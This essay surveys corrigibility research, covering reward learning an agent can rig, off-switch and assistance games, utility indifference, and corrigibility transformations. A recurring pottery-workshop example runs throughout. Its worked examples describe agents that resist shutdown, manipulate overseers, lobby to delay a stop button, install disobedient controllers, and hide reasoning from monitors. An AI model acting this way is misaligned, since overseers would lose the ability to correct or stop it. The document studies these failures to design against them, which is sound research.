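We can draw both readings in one causal influence diagram, a graph of decisions, chance events and utilities in which arrows run from causes to effects. Square brackets mark decisions, and the dotted arrow means the machine knows the word when it chooses what to make.

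```
                  customer's wish ------- B --------+
                         |                          |
                         v                          v
[influence speaker] --> word ------- A -------> (utility)
                         :                          ^
                         v                          |
                  [what to make] -------------------+
```

Of arrows A and B, the diagram has only A if the word defines the goal and only B if the word is evidence.

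*Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams* (Everitt, Ortega and colleagues, 2019) proves a test for which parts of such a diagram an agent could benefit from controlling. A chain of arrows must lead from the part to the utility after we delete any dotted arrows that carry no useful information. The proof covers diagrams with one decision, so we assume the machine decides only what to make, and ask whether it would gain from a change to the word. With arrow A, the word leads straight to the utility, and the machine can gain if the word is changed to "bowls". With arrow B, the only chain from the word to the utility runs through the machine's choice of product. The machine can then gain only from changes that make the word more informative, such as turning off a noisy fan so that the machine hears the speaker better.

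### Learning that the agent can rig

Armstrong, Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg turned this difference into formal definitions in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. In their model, a learning process gives each reward function R a probability once the agent has completed a history h of actions and observations. The process is uninfluenceable if there is a rule P(R | μ), linking reward functions to environments, such that

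P(R | h) = Σ_μ P(R | μ) · P(μ | h).

An environment μ specifies how the world would respond to anything the agent might do. The agent's history is therefore only evidence about which environment the agent is in, as with arrow B.

A process is unriggable if the agent's policy cannot change the expected reward function, which is the probability-weighted average of the possible reward functions. This resembles conservation of expected correctness. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, but some unriggable processes are influenceable.

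Their example is a child who asks one parent whether to become a banker, which is worth 10, or a doctor, which is worth 1, and adopts that parent's answer. If the parents are sure to agree, the answer is already settled whichever one the child asks, so the process is uninfluenceable. If the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the child can choose the career by choosing whom to ask, so the process is riggable.

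Now suppose each parent is equally likely to give either answer, independently of the other. The child can't make either answer more likely, so the process is unriggable. But in the environment where the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", each parent's answer always determines the correct career, so banker and doctor would both have to be correct. No fixed fact about the environment can make both true, so the process is influenceable.

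An agent can exploit a process like this. Suppose a coin toss determines whether an agent plays white or black at chess, and the agent is supposed to win with the colour it gets. Before the toss, it can swap the reward functions so that it is rewarded if its opponent wins. The goal is still equally likely to be a white win or a black win, so the process is unriggable. But losing on purpose is much easier than winning, so the agent makes the swap.

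By the main theorem, every unriggable process has an uninfluenceable counterpart, possibly over a larger set of environments, with the same expected reward function after every history. For the two independent parents, write B for the banker function and D for the doctor function. Let the reward function be 3/2 · B − 1/2 · D if both would say "banker", 3/2 · D − 1/2 · B if both would say "doctor", and 1/2 · B + 1/2 · D if they would disagree. When the mother says "banker", the father is equally likely to agree or disagree, so the expected reward function is the average of the two possible functions, which is B.

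The two processes have the same expected reward functions, so they lead to the same best behaviour. The chess agent would still lose on purpose even if the process were described as uninfluenceable. Defining the goal as a fact about the environment helps only if it is the fact the designer had in mind.

A riggable process can make an agent accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the reward by 1 whichever career is correct. A child whose parents disagree still asks her, because it gets 10 − 1 = 9 by doing so and only 1 by asking the father. Yet asking the father is better under either reward function alone. The paper proves that a process is riggable if and only if some relabelling of its reward functions leads to this kind of sacrifice.

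Armstrong and his co-authors also trained agents on a small grid with money to the north, a stethoscope to the south, and the two parents to either side. Each step reduced the reward by 0.1, and the mother stood farther away than the father. The standard agent used the child's learning process. The counterfactual agent's goal was whatever the mother would say if the agent went to her, and the researchers assumed her answer was correct.

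| Parents' answers | What the standard agent learned to do | Its own estimate | Its correct reward | Counterfactual agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Ask the mother, then take the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Take the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
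| Both "banker" or both "doctor", equally likely | Ask the father and do as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first row, the standard agent already knows the mother's answer but still walks to her to hear it, because only her spoken answer changes its reward function. The second row is the sophisticated cake-or-death problem. In the third row, the agent asks the father because he is closer, and fails whenever he and the mother disagree.

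A designer can make any process uninfluenceable with a counterfactual of this kind. If an agent must maximize whatever reward someone will write down and put in an envelope an hour from now, it can write the note itself. If it must instead maximize what someone would have written had it never been switched on, writing the note doesn't change its goal. The workshop machine's goal could be whatever the speaker would have said if the machine had kept silent. But the paper warns that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certain to be riggable, so designers who want an uninfluenceable process have to settle a great deal in advance, including what counts as asking a parent.

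### Would a Bayesian agent manipulate anyone?

Armstrong and Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, discussed whether researchers would ever build a riggable agent. Armstrong had argued that cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, a design in which an agent infers a person's goal from what the person does, would lead to manipulation. In his example, a robot delivers packages to a person's home or office. An indicator in its utility function depends on which place the person names if asked, and the trip to the office takes more energy. Armstrong expected the robot to force the person to say "home" if it could.

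Christiano asked whether anyone had seen an implementation that would manipulate people in this way, and said he couldn't construct a Bayesian agent that would. In the usual Bayesian approach, a designer specifies how a person's words and actions depend on preferences that existed before the agent first acted, and the agent infers the preferences from the words. An agent that knows it forced the person to say "home" learns nothing from the word, and one that doesn't know its actions affect what people say has no reason to use force. To get a manipulative agent, a designer would have to write the rule for updating directly, instead of deriving it from a model, or use a model in which the agent's actions affect the person's preferences.

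Armstrong replied that most proposals for value learning do violate these assumptions, and that he hadn't seen a decent Bayesian proposal. He added that conservation of expected evidence was not enough, since an agent could force a person to answer at random without changing the expected answer. In the workshop, if the word defines the goal and listening to the speaker takes effort, the machine would rather toss a coin to pick the word, which is the same fault as asking the nearer parent.

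He also gave an example of a Bayesian agent with a bad model. Suppose an agent assumes people are perfectly rational, threatens someone with a gun, and tells them to say they are as happy as possible. An agent with a sensible model would conclude that the person is lying, but this one concludes that people like being threatened. Christiano regarded taking people's statements at face value as abandoning the Bayesian approach, while Armstrong insisted that fitting preferences to an assumption of perfect rationality was fully Bayesian.

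Christiano seems right that the agent wouldn't threaten anyone to change its own beliefs. If it could predict what the person would say at gunpoint, it would already believe that people enjoy being threatened. But it might threaten people because of that belief. A designer can prevent this only with a better model of how people's words relate to what they want, which Christiano agreed is very difficult to specify.

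### Assistance games and the off-switch

Researchers now call these problems assistance games. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) defines them as games in which a human and a robot share a reward that depends on a goal only the human knows. At each step the human acts first, and the robot sees the action before choosing its own. The robot's uncertainty about the goal gives it a reason to pay attention to the human.

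The off-switch game, which Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues introduced in 2017, applies this idea to shutdown. The robot can act at once, switch itself off for a utility of 0, or wait for a person, who either approves the action or switches the robot off. Suppose the workshop machine is about to fire a batch of bowls. The batch is worth 30 if the customer wants it and −10 if not, because the clay is wasted, and the two cases are equally likely. Acting at once has an expected utility of 1/2 · 30 − 1/2 · 10 = 10. If the person always decides correctly, waiting has an expected utility of 1/2 · 30 + 1/2 · 0 = 15, so the machine waits.

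*The Multi-Agent Off-Switch Game* (Agrawal, Ebadian and Hammond, 2026) models a person who makes mistakes. The person approves an action of utility u with probability 1/(1 + e^(−u/β)), where a larger β means more mistakes. If the robot's beliefs about u follow a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation σ, it waits for the person's decision only when m lies between −σ²/(2β) and σ²/(2β). With σ = 4 and β = 2, the limits are −4 and 4, so a robot that expects a utility of 5 acts without approval, and one that expects −5 switches itself off without asking. As with the speaker who is right 70 per cent of the time, the robot overrides people it considers too unreliable.

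*The Veto Variable* (2026) cites a related result by Smitha Milli and colleagues. When a person isn't perfectly rational, a robot can do better for them by acting on the preferences it infers than by following the literal order, provided that its model of the person is good.

A robot can also be too confident for people to correct even if nobody makes a mistake. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac use a game in which a person and a robot take turns building one of two Tetris shapes. After two blocks, the first shape needs the person's next block at the side, while the second needs one block at the side and one on top, in either order. If the person adds a block at the side, the robot reasons that someone building the first shape would certainly do this and someone building the second would do it half the time, so the evidence favours the first shape by only 2 to 1. If the robot was initially more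 than 2/3 confident in the second shape, it still thinks the second more likely and completes it. A block on top would favour the second shape even more, so a person who wants the first shape cannot stop the robot from building the second.

Their solution is for the robot to interpret the person's move as a message. Someone who wanted the second shape could have made this clear by placing the block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. In games of this type, a robot that reasons this way lets the person communicate any goal, whatever the robot initially believed. Critics have worried that this relies on people choosing their moves to teach the robot. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac argue that this reasoning makes the robot more responsive to people even if they don't.

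### Fully updated deference

If a robot defers to people only because they know something it doesn't, it may stop deferring once it has learned what they know. Researchers at Yudkowsky's organization, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), call this the problem of fully updated deference. In the formula for error-prone people, reducing σ from 4 to 1 shrinks the limits from 4 to 0.25, so the robot acts without approval far more often. A robot with other sources of information may also prefer to disable its off-switch, learn the rest of what it wants to know, and only then decide whether to act. *The Veto Variable* notes that Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had pointed this out themselves.

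*CIRL corrigibility is fragile* points out that this might not matter if the robot has learned people's preferences perfectly. The danger is that it has learned something else. *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) imagines an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour. The AI can ask people what the colour is, then get rid of them and make the paperclips, so their knowing the colour doesn't ensure that it will let them shut it down.

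The same post includes a debate between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley and helped develop assistance games. Russell objected that the AI in the example is certain of a terrible goal, which could happen only if its designers had given every other goal a probability of zero. He argued that if its final goal were instead 0.1 per cent different from the true one, and people got at least 99.9 per cent of the possible value, they would probably still be far better off than through their own efforts. He also argued that the AI has no reason to stop people from switching it off unless it is already certain what they will decide. Even continuing to observe can do harm, he said, for instance if the AI is blocking a railway line, so it should also let people decide whether it keeps observing.

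Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop deferring once further evidence is no longer worth gathering, even if it is still uncertain. If it can foresee that point, it will protect itself now. He expects any learning rule anyone knows how to write down would lead the AI to a goal far from what people value. Even a perfect rule would produce an AI that people never need to stop, rather than one they can stop.

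According to the post, their main disagreement is whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human preferences that no evidence can correct. Suppose the machine in the workshop considers only cups and bowls, but a customer wants plates. No instruction can raise the probability of plates above zero, so if the customer shouts at the machine to stop making bowls, it concludes that they want cups. Russell's answer is to include plates from the start, which is easy in a workshop but much harder when nobody can list everything that people might want.

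### Later work, and wishes that can change

*AssistanceZero* (2025) develops methods for solving larger assistance games, and suggests that these games could remove the incentives for deception that exist when AI systems are trained on human feedback. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) treats shutdown as an assistance game in which the robot can block or cause its own shutdown. It pairs each result with a 1 if the robot is shut down and a 0 if it isn't. These pairs resemble the workshop's pairs of instruction and product, but the paper requires people's preferences about shutdown to be independent of their preferences about results. Instructions such as "cups" can't meet such a requirement, because their purpose is to change which product is better.

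Agrawal and colleagues show that robots that would wait for approval when alone may not wait when together. Suppose two countries each have an AI system that responds to cyberattacks. If one system is off, the other gets 5 by waiting and 4 by acting, so it waits. If both are on and both wait, each gets 6. But if one acts, the other gets 2 by waiting and 3 by acting. A system that expects the other to act will therefore act too, and each then gets 3.

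These games usually assume that the robot cannot influence the human's goal. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) lets the person's preference change from round to round, but requires the whole sequence of preferences to be fixed before the game begins. This assumption fails if a robot can change what people want. Some of those changes may be legitimate, as Carroll and colleagues point out, so a designer cannot simply forbid all influence.

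In terms of the diagram, the machine can then influence the customer's wish as well as the word. Suppose it can display bowls in the workshop window until every customer wants them. If its utility depends on what customers want when they collect their order, the display raises its expected utility from 20 to 30, just as forging the word did when the word defined the goal. The offsets matter again, because the machine can now change which of them applies. If its utility depends on what customers wanted before they saw the window, the machine has no such reason to display bowls, but it will make cups for someone who has sincerely come to prefer bowls.

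## Adjusting the single function so that the agent does not care which instruction comes

With raw counts, the workshop machine has a reason to forge an order for bowls. If we add an offset of 20 to the utility of every result under "cups", a full order of either kind is worth 30, so the machine no longer has that reason but still fills every order. In this approach, which researchers call utility indifference, the designer chooses the offsets so that the agent expects the same utility whichever signal comes.

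Counting each cup three times would also make both orders worth 30, but unlike the offset, it would change which tool the machine takes in the morning.

A fixed offset works only while nothing else changes. Suppose a fault in the kiln limits the machine to 15 bowls. An order for bowls is now worth 15 and an order for cups is still worth 30, so the machine would give up as much as 15 to turn an order for bowls into an order for cups. If a larger kiln let it make 60 bowls, it would again prefer an order for bowls.

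### A button that stops the machine

Most work on indifference concerns an instruction to stop. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, consider an agent with a shutdown button. Until someone presses the button, the agent should maximize U_N, the programmers' first attempt to describe what they want. Once someone presses it, the agent should maximize U_S, which rewards shutting down safely. The researchers use the button as a small model of the wider problem of correcting an agent that has the wrong goal, and don't expect anyone to control advanced AI with a literal one.

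They look for a single function U, built from U_N and U_S, that meets five conditions:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or to get someone else to press it.
4. It builds other agents, including its own successors, only if they also obey the button.
5. Otherwise, it maximizes U_N.

Soares and colleagues reject the simpler approach of subtracting utility when the agent lies to the programmers or blocks the button, because the agent would still have an incentive to avoid shutdown and would search for ways that the penalties don't cover. They would rather not build a system that runs this search, even if they expected the search to fail.

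In their model, the agent acts, observes whether anyone has pressed the button, and acts again. The obvious way to combine the functions is to let U equal U_N if nobody presses the button and U_S if somebody does, as in the joining formula for cups and bowls. The agent's behaviour then depends on how much a safe shutdown is worth.

Suppose the workshop machine will make 30 bowls if nobody stops it, a safe shutdown is worth c, and there is an even chance that someone will press the button. By locking the door, the machine can reduce that chance to 0.1, but this takes time and costs it 2 bowls. Its expected utilities are:

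Leave the door open: 0.5 · 30 + 0.5 · c

Lock the door: 0.9 · 28 + 0.1 · c

The machine locks the door if c is below 25.5. Suppose it can instead spend the same 2 bowls on provoking people, which raises the chance of a press to 0.9. It does this if c is above 30.5. When c is between these limits, neither action is worth 2 bowls, but the limits move towards 30 as manipulation takes fewer bowls. Soares and colleagues prove that limits like these exist whenever an agent can give something up to make a press more or less likely. They warn that setting c too high could be very dangerous, since an agent that can't reach its own button might do harm on purpose to make people press it.

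Setting c to exactly 30 removes both incentives, but only while the machine expects to make 30 bowls. In the paper's example of how this balance can fail, an agent wins the lottery after it starts running, expects to achieve more with the money, and so gains a reason to avoid shutdown.

### An offset computed from expectations

Soares and colleagues therefore examine a version of a technique by Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, in which the offset depends on the agent's first action a:

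U = U_N if nobody presses the button

U = U_S + f(a) if somebody does

f(a) = E[U_N | no press; a] − E[U_S | press; a]

The first term of f adds the utility the agent would expect without a press, and the second subtracts the utility it expects from shutting down. If a safe shutdown is worth 1, f is 30 − 1 = 29 when the machine leaves the door open and 28 − 1 = 27 when it locks the door. Leaving the door open is then worth 30 and locking it is worth 28, whether or not anyone presses the button, so the machine leaves it open however likely a press is. If someone presses the button, f is a constant by the time the machine makes its last choice, so it shuts down just as a machine with U_S alone would.

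In general, the expected utility of any first action is

E[U; a] = E[U_N | no press; a].

The agent won't give up anything merely to change the probability that someone presses the button. But the same equation means that before the agent sees whether the button is pressed, it acts as if nobody will ever press it. This leads to two failures.

One problem is that the agent won't give up anything to keep its shutdown working. In the paper's example, an agent on a building site writes the software that controls the heavy machinery. Suppose the workshop machine has to install a controller for its kiln, and choosing one that obeys the button means making 29 bowls instead of 30. Suppose also that U_S assigns −1000 to a shutdown that leaves the kiln burning. With the disobedient controller, f rises to 30 + 1000 = 1030, which cancels the −1000 and leaves the machine with 30. With the obedient controller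 it gets 29, so it installs the disobedient one, and would do so however much harm a burning kiln could cause.

Soares and colleagues conclude that two of their conditions conflict. If the agent has to behave exactly like a U_N-maximizer until the button is pressed, it can't also use resources to make sure it will obey the press later. They leave open how many resources it should use for this.

The other failure is a kind of wishful thinking. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If it just watches, its expected utility is 5. But it can build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button then stays unpressed only if the coin lands heads, so E[U_N | no press] is 10 and the agent builds the arm.

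An agent like this will take very bad gambles. Suppose the workshop machine can make 30 bowls for certain or try a new glaze, which has a 1 in 10 chance of giving 60 bowls and otherwise ruins the whole batch. The glaze yields 6 bowls on average. But if an arm will press the button whenever the glaze fails, the machine values the gamble at 60 bowls and takes it. For similar reasons, an agent that expects people to shut it down after what it considers good news has an incentive to change how they react. An agent that can't build an arm might commit itself to doing something destructive after bad luck, so that people press the button.

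Soares and colleagues compare this to evidential decision theory, under which an agent should choose the action it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. The philosopher David Lewis criticized that theory for recommending "an irrational policy of managing the news". Soares and colleagues suggest that counterfactual reasoning might solve the problem. The agent would ask what would have happened in this case if nobody had pressed the button, instead of averaging over the cases in which nobody presses it.

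### Paying for a change when it happens

Armstrong's post *Proper value learning through indifference* gives a formula that works this way. He introduces it with a donor who gives £10 a day to the Against Malaria Foundation and thinks that a pound given to Oxfam does a tenth as much good. If someone else gives £9 to the foundation, the donor can give the £10 to Oxfam instead, and by the donor's own standards nothing is lost. In the same way, when an agent's utility function changes from v to w, the agent receives

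E(v | v stays) − E(w | v changes to w),

calculated at the moment of the change. His original version subtracted the expected value of v after the change rather than that of w. If w is just v minus 10, the agent acts the same way under both functions, so the original version paid it nothing and it would have resisted losing 10. The corrected version pays it 10.

With this formula, the agent gains nothing by building the arm. If the coin lands tails and the arm presses the button, the agent already has a losing coin and would have got nothing even if its function had stayed the same, so its compensation for U_N is 0. Building the arm is therefore worth 1/2 · 10 + 1/2 · 0 = 5, the same as watching. The table compares the two methods for the glaze.

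| Plan | Average over cases with no press | Compensation at the press |
|---|---|---|
| Make 30 bowls | 30 | 30 |
| Try the glaze | 6 | 6 |
| Try the glaze, with an arm that presses the button if it fails | 60 | 6 |

The formula also works when the kiln is faulty. If the machine can make only 15 bowls when the speaker switches it to cups, it receives 15 in total, so it has no incentive to seek the switch.

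The agent still acts as if its current function will last. Suppose the machine can make 10 cups now or wait and make 12 later, but it knows the order will change to bowls before then. It waits, so it makes no cups. The present-function agent would also wait, because it wrongly expects to keep its function. The compensated machine knows its function will change, but waits because it expects to be credited with the 12 cups it would have made.

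Compensation also means that an outcome must include what the agent would have done if the signal had been different. In the game where an agent sends A or B twice, no fixed function over the four sequences could represent the present-function agent. The compensated function can, but it has to give the same sequence different values. If the agent is free to choose, it sends A and then B, which is worth 10 because with its original function it would have sent A twice and got 10. If it had bound itself to AB from the start, AB would be worth −1, because it would have had to send AB even with its original function.

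A commenter objected that an indifferent AI wouldn't resist a saboteur who changed its values. Armstrong replied that the designer has to specify which events trigger the compensation, such as certain conversations with certain people, and that the AI would resist any other change to its values. He also said Christiano had convinced him that the method solves the ultra-sophisticated cake-or-death problem, in which an agent avoids hearing a statement that links facts to values.

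### A car factory that doesn't lobby

*Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (Holtman, 2020) extended indifference to agents that act over many steps and can change their own reward functions. Holtman tested it on a simulated agent that runs a car factory. At each step, the agent can build 10 petrol cars, build 10 electric cars, or build 9 petrol cars and lobby people to press a button earlier or later. Before the press, a petrol car is worth 2 and an electric car 1. After it, a petrol car is worth −2. If the agent doesn't lobby, people press the button at the end of step 6.

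Without compensation, the agent lobbies for a delay. If each act of lobbying postpones the press by two steps, the agent delays it for the whole run. Holtman also varied the value of an electric car after the press, in a setting where each act of lobbying moved the press by 0.6 of a step. At a value of 1.5 the agent lobbied for a later press, and at 2.5 it lobbied for an earlier one. It stopped lobbying only at 2, so the designer would have to set the value correctly in advance.

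His solution is a correction that the agent calculates when someone presses the button:

f = V_N − V_S.

V_N is the total reward an agent with the normal function could expect from that point on, and V_S is the same total for an agent with the shutdown function. With this correction, the agent didn't lobby at any tested level of influence. It built petrol cars for six steps and electric cars afterwards.

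He also simulated the function from Soares and colleagues and found another problem. If the agent is certain that someone will press the button, the expected utility given no press is undefined, because it is an average over cases that have zero total probability. His simulator replaced the undefined value with 0, and the agent lobbied. In another test, the agent could gamble on making 20 cars or none, and an arm pressed the button if the agent lost. The agent based on their function gambled at every probability of winning he tried, down to 0.3. The agent with his own correction gambled when the probability was above 1/2 and was indifferent at exactly 1/2.

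However, the corrected agent wastes resources. At step 6, it paid to upgrade the petrol line just before the press made the upgrade useless. It also refused to give up one petrol car to prevent an accident that would disable electric production at step 10.

Holtman proves that such an agent will protect its shutdown function, as long as there is some chance of a press. The correction subtracts what an agent with the original shutdown function could achieve. If the agent let someone corrupt that function, its later self would achieve less than the amount subtracted, and nothing would make up the difference. But if an accident destroys the equipment it needs after the press, the amount subtracted falls too, so the agent doesn't protect the equipment.

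To fix this, Holtman adds a penalty of 10,000 at any step before the press when V_S is below a minimum. With the penalty, the agent prevents the accident and stops building assembly lines that would keep making petrol cars after the press. The penalty doesn't cover a line that makes only petrol engines, because the shutdown function counts only finished cars. For that case, he relies on advanced agents wanting to keep control of any helpers they build, since their plans may change.

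### What the proof requires

Holtman's main proof makes three assumptions. The first is that the agent always has a best action that leaves its reward function intact. The second is that the rewards do not depend on which function is stored inside the agent, and the third is that nothing else in the world depends on the stored function either.

Without the last assumption, the agent can inflate its compensation by building a device that scans its reward function and sabotages electric production if it finds the pure shutdown function there. The device never goes off, because the agent's real function is the combined one. But when the agent calculates V_S, it imagines an agent with the pure shutdown function, which would set the device off and achieve very little, so V_S falls and the compensation rises. Holtman found this problem when he couldn't complete the proof without the assumption.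 He then redefined V_S so that the imagined agent still stores the combined function, which makes the device useless and leaves only an assumption of the first kind.

That assumption can fail too. In one simulation, a visitor offers the agent extra petrol cars if it removes the correction from its reward function. The agent refuses 4 cars but accepts 6, and then starts to lobby. With a penalty of 10,000 for any change to the function, the visitor would have to offer more than 5,000 cars. But an agent with such a large penalty might devote a lot of resources to protecting itself from meteorites, or give in to anyone who threatened to alter its function.

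An indifferent agent also has no reason to leave the button alone if pressing it doesn't lower its utility. When Holtman let the agent press or disable the button without losing any production, both were among its best actions. When pressing or disabling it slightly increased production, the agent always did one or the other. Designers therefore have to make sure that interfering with the button lowers the agent's utility. He suggests a system in which the agent keeps its normal function only while it receives encrypted messages from a control centre, so that people can "press the button" by no longer sending them.

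### No reason to corrupt the signal or to protect it

Armstrong's *Learning values versus indifference* compares an indifferent agent with one that is uncertain about its values and wants to learn them. The workshop machine with raw counts behaves like the learning agent. It would give up to 5 to repair a broken intercom and hear its order, but it also has a reason to influence what the speaker says.

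Suppose an indifferent machine is making bowls and will receive compensation if the speaker switches it to cups. It expects a utility of 30 whatever the speaker says. It therefore won't give up any utility to influence the speaker, but it also won't give up any to repair the intercom.

Armstrong considered compensating the agent so that every answer was worth the same but hearing the answer was still worth something. The fixed offset of 20 does this while the kiln works. Either order is worth 30 if the machine hears it. If the machine doesn't hear the order, the best it can do is make bowls, which is worth 1/2 · 20 + 1/2 · 30 = 25. The machine would therefore give up as much as 5 to hear the order, but nothing to change it.

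He reported that he couldn't get this compromise to work properly. One difficulty appears in the workshop example. If we update the offset so that an order for cups is always worth as much as an order for bowls, a tool that lets the machine make 4 more cups lowers the offset by 4. The machine then has no reason to take the tool, even if "cups" is almost certain. But extra bowls would increase its utility under both orders.

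A commenter on *Learning values versus indifference* pointed out that treating people's words as evidence would also remove the motive to manipulate them. But a commenter on *Proper value learning through indifference* argued that nobody knows how to define the fixed fact that those words would be evidence about, at least for an early AI system. The same commenter said it is easy to tell such a system to use whatever value the programmers enter in a certain field. Indifference would then give the system some of the protection that a better definition would provide.

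### Why a fixed ranking of results isn't enough

A more general argument suggests that no ordinary utility function over results could do what indifference is meant to do. Suppose the machine can make cups, bowls or plates, and its utility depends only on the product. It will have to make whatever the speaker names if it leaves the intercom connected, but it can choose the product itself if it disconnects the intercom.

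If the speaker is going to say "cups", staying connected means the machine will make cups. But it could also make cups after disconnecting, so it can never strictly prefer to stay connected. It is willing to stay connected only if it likes cups at least as much as bowls and plates. To be willing whatever the speaker is going to say, it must like all three equally.

We can try to solve this by including in the outcome whether someone ordered the product. If every ordered product is worth more than every unordered one, the machine strictly prefers to stay connected. But the same ranking gives the machine a reason to pester the speaker for an order on days when the speaker wasn't going to order anything. To remove that reason, we would have to make some unordered product worth at least as much as any ordered one. But then the machine would no longer strictly prefer to stay connected on days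 when an order is coming.

The argument assumes that utility depends only on the final outcome, and that the same ranking of outcomes applies whatever the speaker was going to do. It also requires a strict preference for accepting orders, whereas indifference requires only a tie. Compensation avoids the contradiction because it depends on what would have happened without the signal, which the final outcome doesn't record. A designer could also penalize the act of disconnecting the intercom, but would then have to list every way of doing so, which is why Soares and colleagues rejected penalties.

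### The renewed dispute

The essay *Why Corrigibility is Hard and Important* restarted this discussion. It reprints parts of MIRI's online supplement to the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which explain why its researchers are so confident that advanced AI will be hard to correct. In an imagined conversation, a computer scientist suggests joining two functions with a button and scaling them so that both are worth the same. MIRI answers that this works only for a moment, since any setback would make the AI want to press the button. The computer scientist then proposes another idea, which turns out to be equivalent to the AI believing that nobody can ever press the button. Such an AI would frighten its users after every setback so that they pressed it. MIRI held workshops on the problem with mathematicians, but nobody found a good solution.

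One reader thought of a solution within minutes of reading this, and then learned that it was nearly the same as Armstrong's. In the reader's example, Bob is hurrying to Tower Bridge and earns £1 for every minute left before midnight when he arrives. Alice may radio him at any time and tell him to go to St Paul's Cathedral instead. If he is then 20 minutes from the bridge and 30 from the cathedral, he gets an extra £10 for the 10 additional minutes. Bob therefore has no reason to interfere with the radio, and he won't add a minute to his trip to take a route that passes close to both places. The reader thought this fully solved the narrow problem of switching between two functions, and wondered why the book treated the problem as open.

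The reader seems right about that narrow problem. MIRI's objection applies to the 2015 function, which averages over the cases with no press. If Bob gets lost and the compensation depends on where he is when the radio sounds, he gains nothing by making it sound. But he plans his route as if the radio will never sound, so part of the objection remains.

MIRI's researchers also wanted an AI to keep the button working and install it in every machine it built, but Bob wouldn't pay for new batteries for the radio. Holtman's penalty provides some of the missing motivation, but the designer has to add it separately and decide what it covers. The essay also argues that training is likely to produce only a rough imitation of corrigibility, which could fail as an AI becomes more capable. A formula for compensation doesn't solve this problem, since developers would still have to train the AI to follow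 it. Other readers complained that MIRI had mostly studied agents that maximize expected utility, and that its failures might be weak evidence about other agents, such as those with incomplete preferences.

In *Corrigibility Transformation*, Hudson (2025) first lets the agent refuse any request without penalty, so that it has no reason to give up anything to prevent requests. He then rewards each action with the total the agent would expect if it refused, whether or not it does, plus a small bonus δ for accepting. Suppose there is an even chance that someone will ask the workshop machine to stop before it makes its 30 bowls, and that disconnecting the intercom would mean making 2 fewer bowls.

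| Plan | Original value | New reward |
|---|---|---|
| Work, and refuse any request | 30 | 30 |
| Work, and accept any request | 15 | 30 + δ |
| Disconnect the intercom, and refuse | 28 | 28 |
| Disconnect the intercom, and accept | 28 | 28 + δ |

The machine now works normally and strictly prefers to accept a request, but has no reason to provoke one. The agent receives the reward as soon as it chooses an action and cares only about the current reward, so it doesn't try to protect future rewards. It still plans ahead, because the reward is a prediction of long-term results.

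Hudson proves that this works for any goal that assigns no intrinsic value to which goal the agent has, and that it doesn't reduce performance before a request arrives. The performance result assumes, much as Holtman's main proof does, that the world responds to the agent's actions and not to its stored goal. In his grid experiments, agents trained in the standard way avoided shutdown, while those trained with the new rewards accepted it. With language models, he changed only the prompt, which greatly reduced how often they disguised their reasoning to keep a monitor from catching them and shutting them down.

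Hudson says that Holtman's method, like some earlier work, can't handle an agent that is aware of itself or of the shutdown signal. This seems too harsh, since Holtman's model includes both the reward function and the button. But Holtman's method requires the agent to predict its future under two functions, whereas Hudson's requires only a prediction of what would happen if the agent refused. Hudson's method shares a weakness with indifference. The agent has no reason to repair the intercom, because it chooses the actions that would be best if it were going to refuse every request. Hudson offers an extension that deals with any agents the original agent builds.

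It isn't even clear that an agent should be neutral about whether people stop it. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) drops the condition that an agent must not cause shutdown requests, because people may want the agent to encourage such requests if its actions would otherwise lead to a catastrophe. Suppose the workshop machine discovers that its glaze is poisonous. If its current function counts only bowls and it is indifferent to whether the button is pressed, it has no reason to warn anyone, even though a warning would lead someone to press the button.

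## Designs that keep the utility functions separate

With utility indifference, the designer adjusts one utility function until the agent expects the same utility from either instruction. Other designs avoid putting the utilities for the two instructions on one scale, either by letting the agent prefer an option only when several utility functions agree or by giving one function priority over another. A related design averages the agent's current function with those it may have later. For each design, we can ask whether a single function would produce the same choices.

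### When several functions have to agree

Robert Aumann dropped Completeness from the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms in *Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (1962). He showed that a single utility function can still represent incomplete preferences in one direction. If the agent prefers X to Y, X has the higher expected utility. But X may also have the higher expected utility when the agent doesn't rank the two, so the function doesn't show which pairs are unranked.

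Juan Dubra, Fabio Maccheroni and Efe Ok solved this problem in *Expected Utility Theory without the Completeness Axiom* (2004) by using a set of functions. If an agent's preferences over lotteries are transitive and satisfy Independence and a form of Continuity, there is a set of utility functions such that the agent ranks X at least as high as Y exactly when

E[u(X)] ≥ E[u(Y)] for every u in the set.

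The cup and bowl functions form a set of this kind, but a machine that required them to agree would leave 10 cups and 30 bowls unranked even after receiving an instruction. To follow instructions, it needs functions over pairs of instruction and product. Suppose it requires agreement among all the functions that the joining formula can produce, with every positive scale and every offset. These functions agree about what to make after each instruction, so the machine follows every instruction. They disagree about whether an instruction to make cups is better than an instruction to make bowls, because a large enough offset can rank either one higher, so the machine leaves the two instructions unranked.

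In the morning, this machine prefers either tool to no tool, because extra products never lower utility under any function in the set. But it can't rank the cup tool against the bowl tool, because that ranking depends on the functions' scales. It also can't rank listening to the speaker against forging an order for bowls, even if forging uses up the clay for nine bowls, so its preferences don't rule out forging. The designer has to specify what the machine does when its options are unranked.

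### Leaving the time of shutdown unranked

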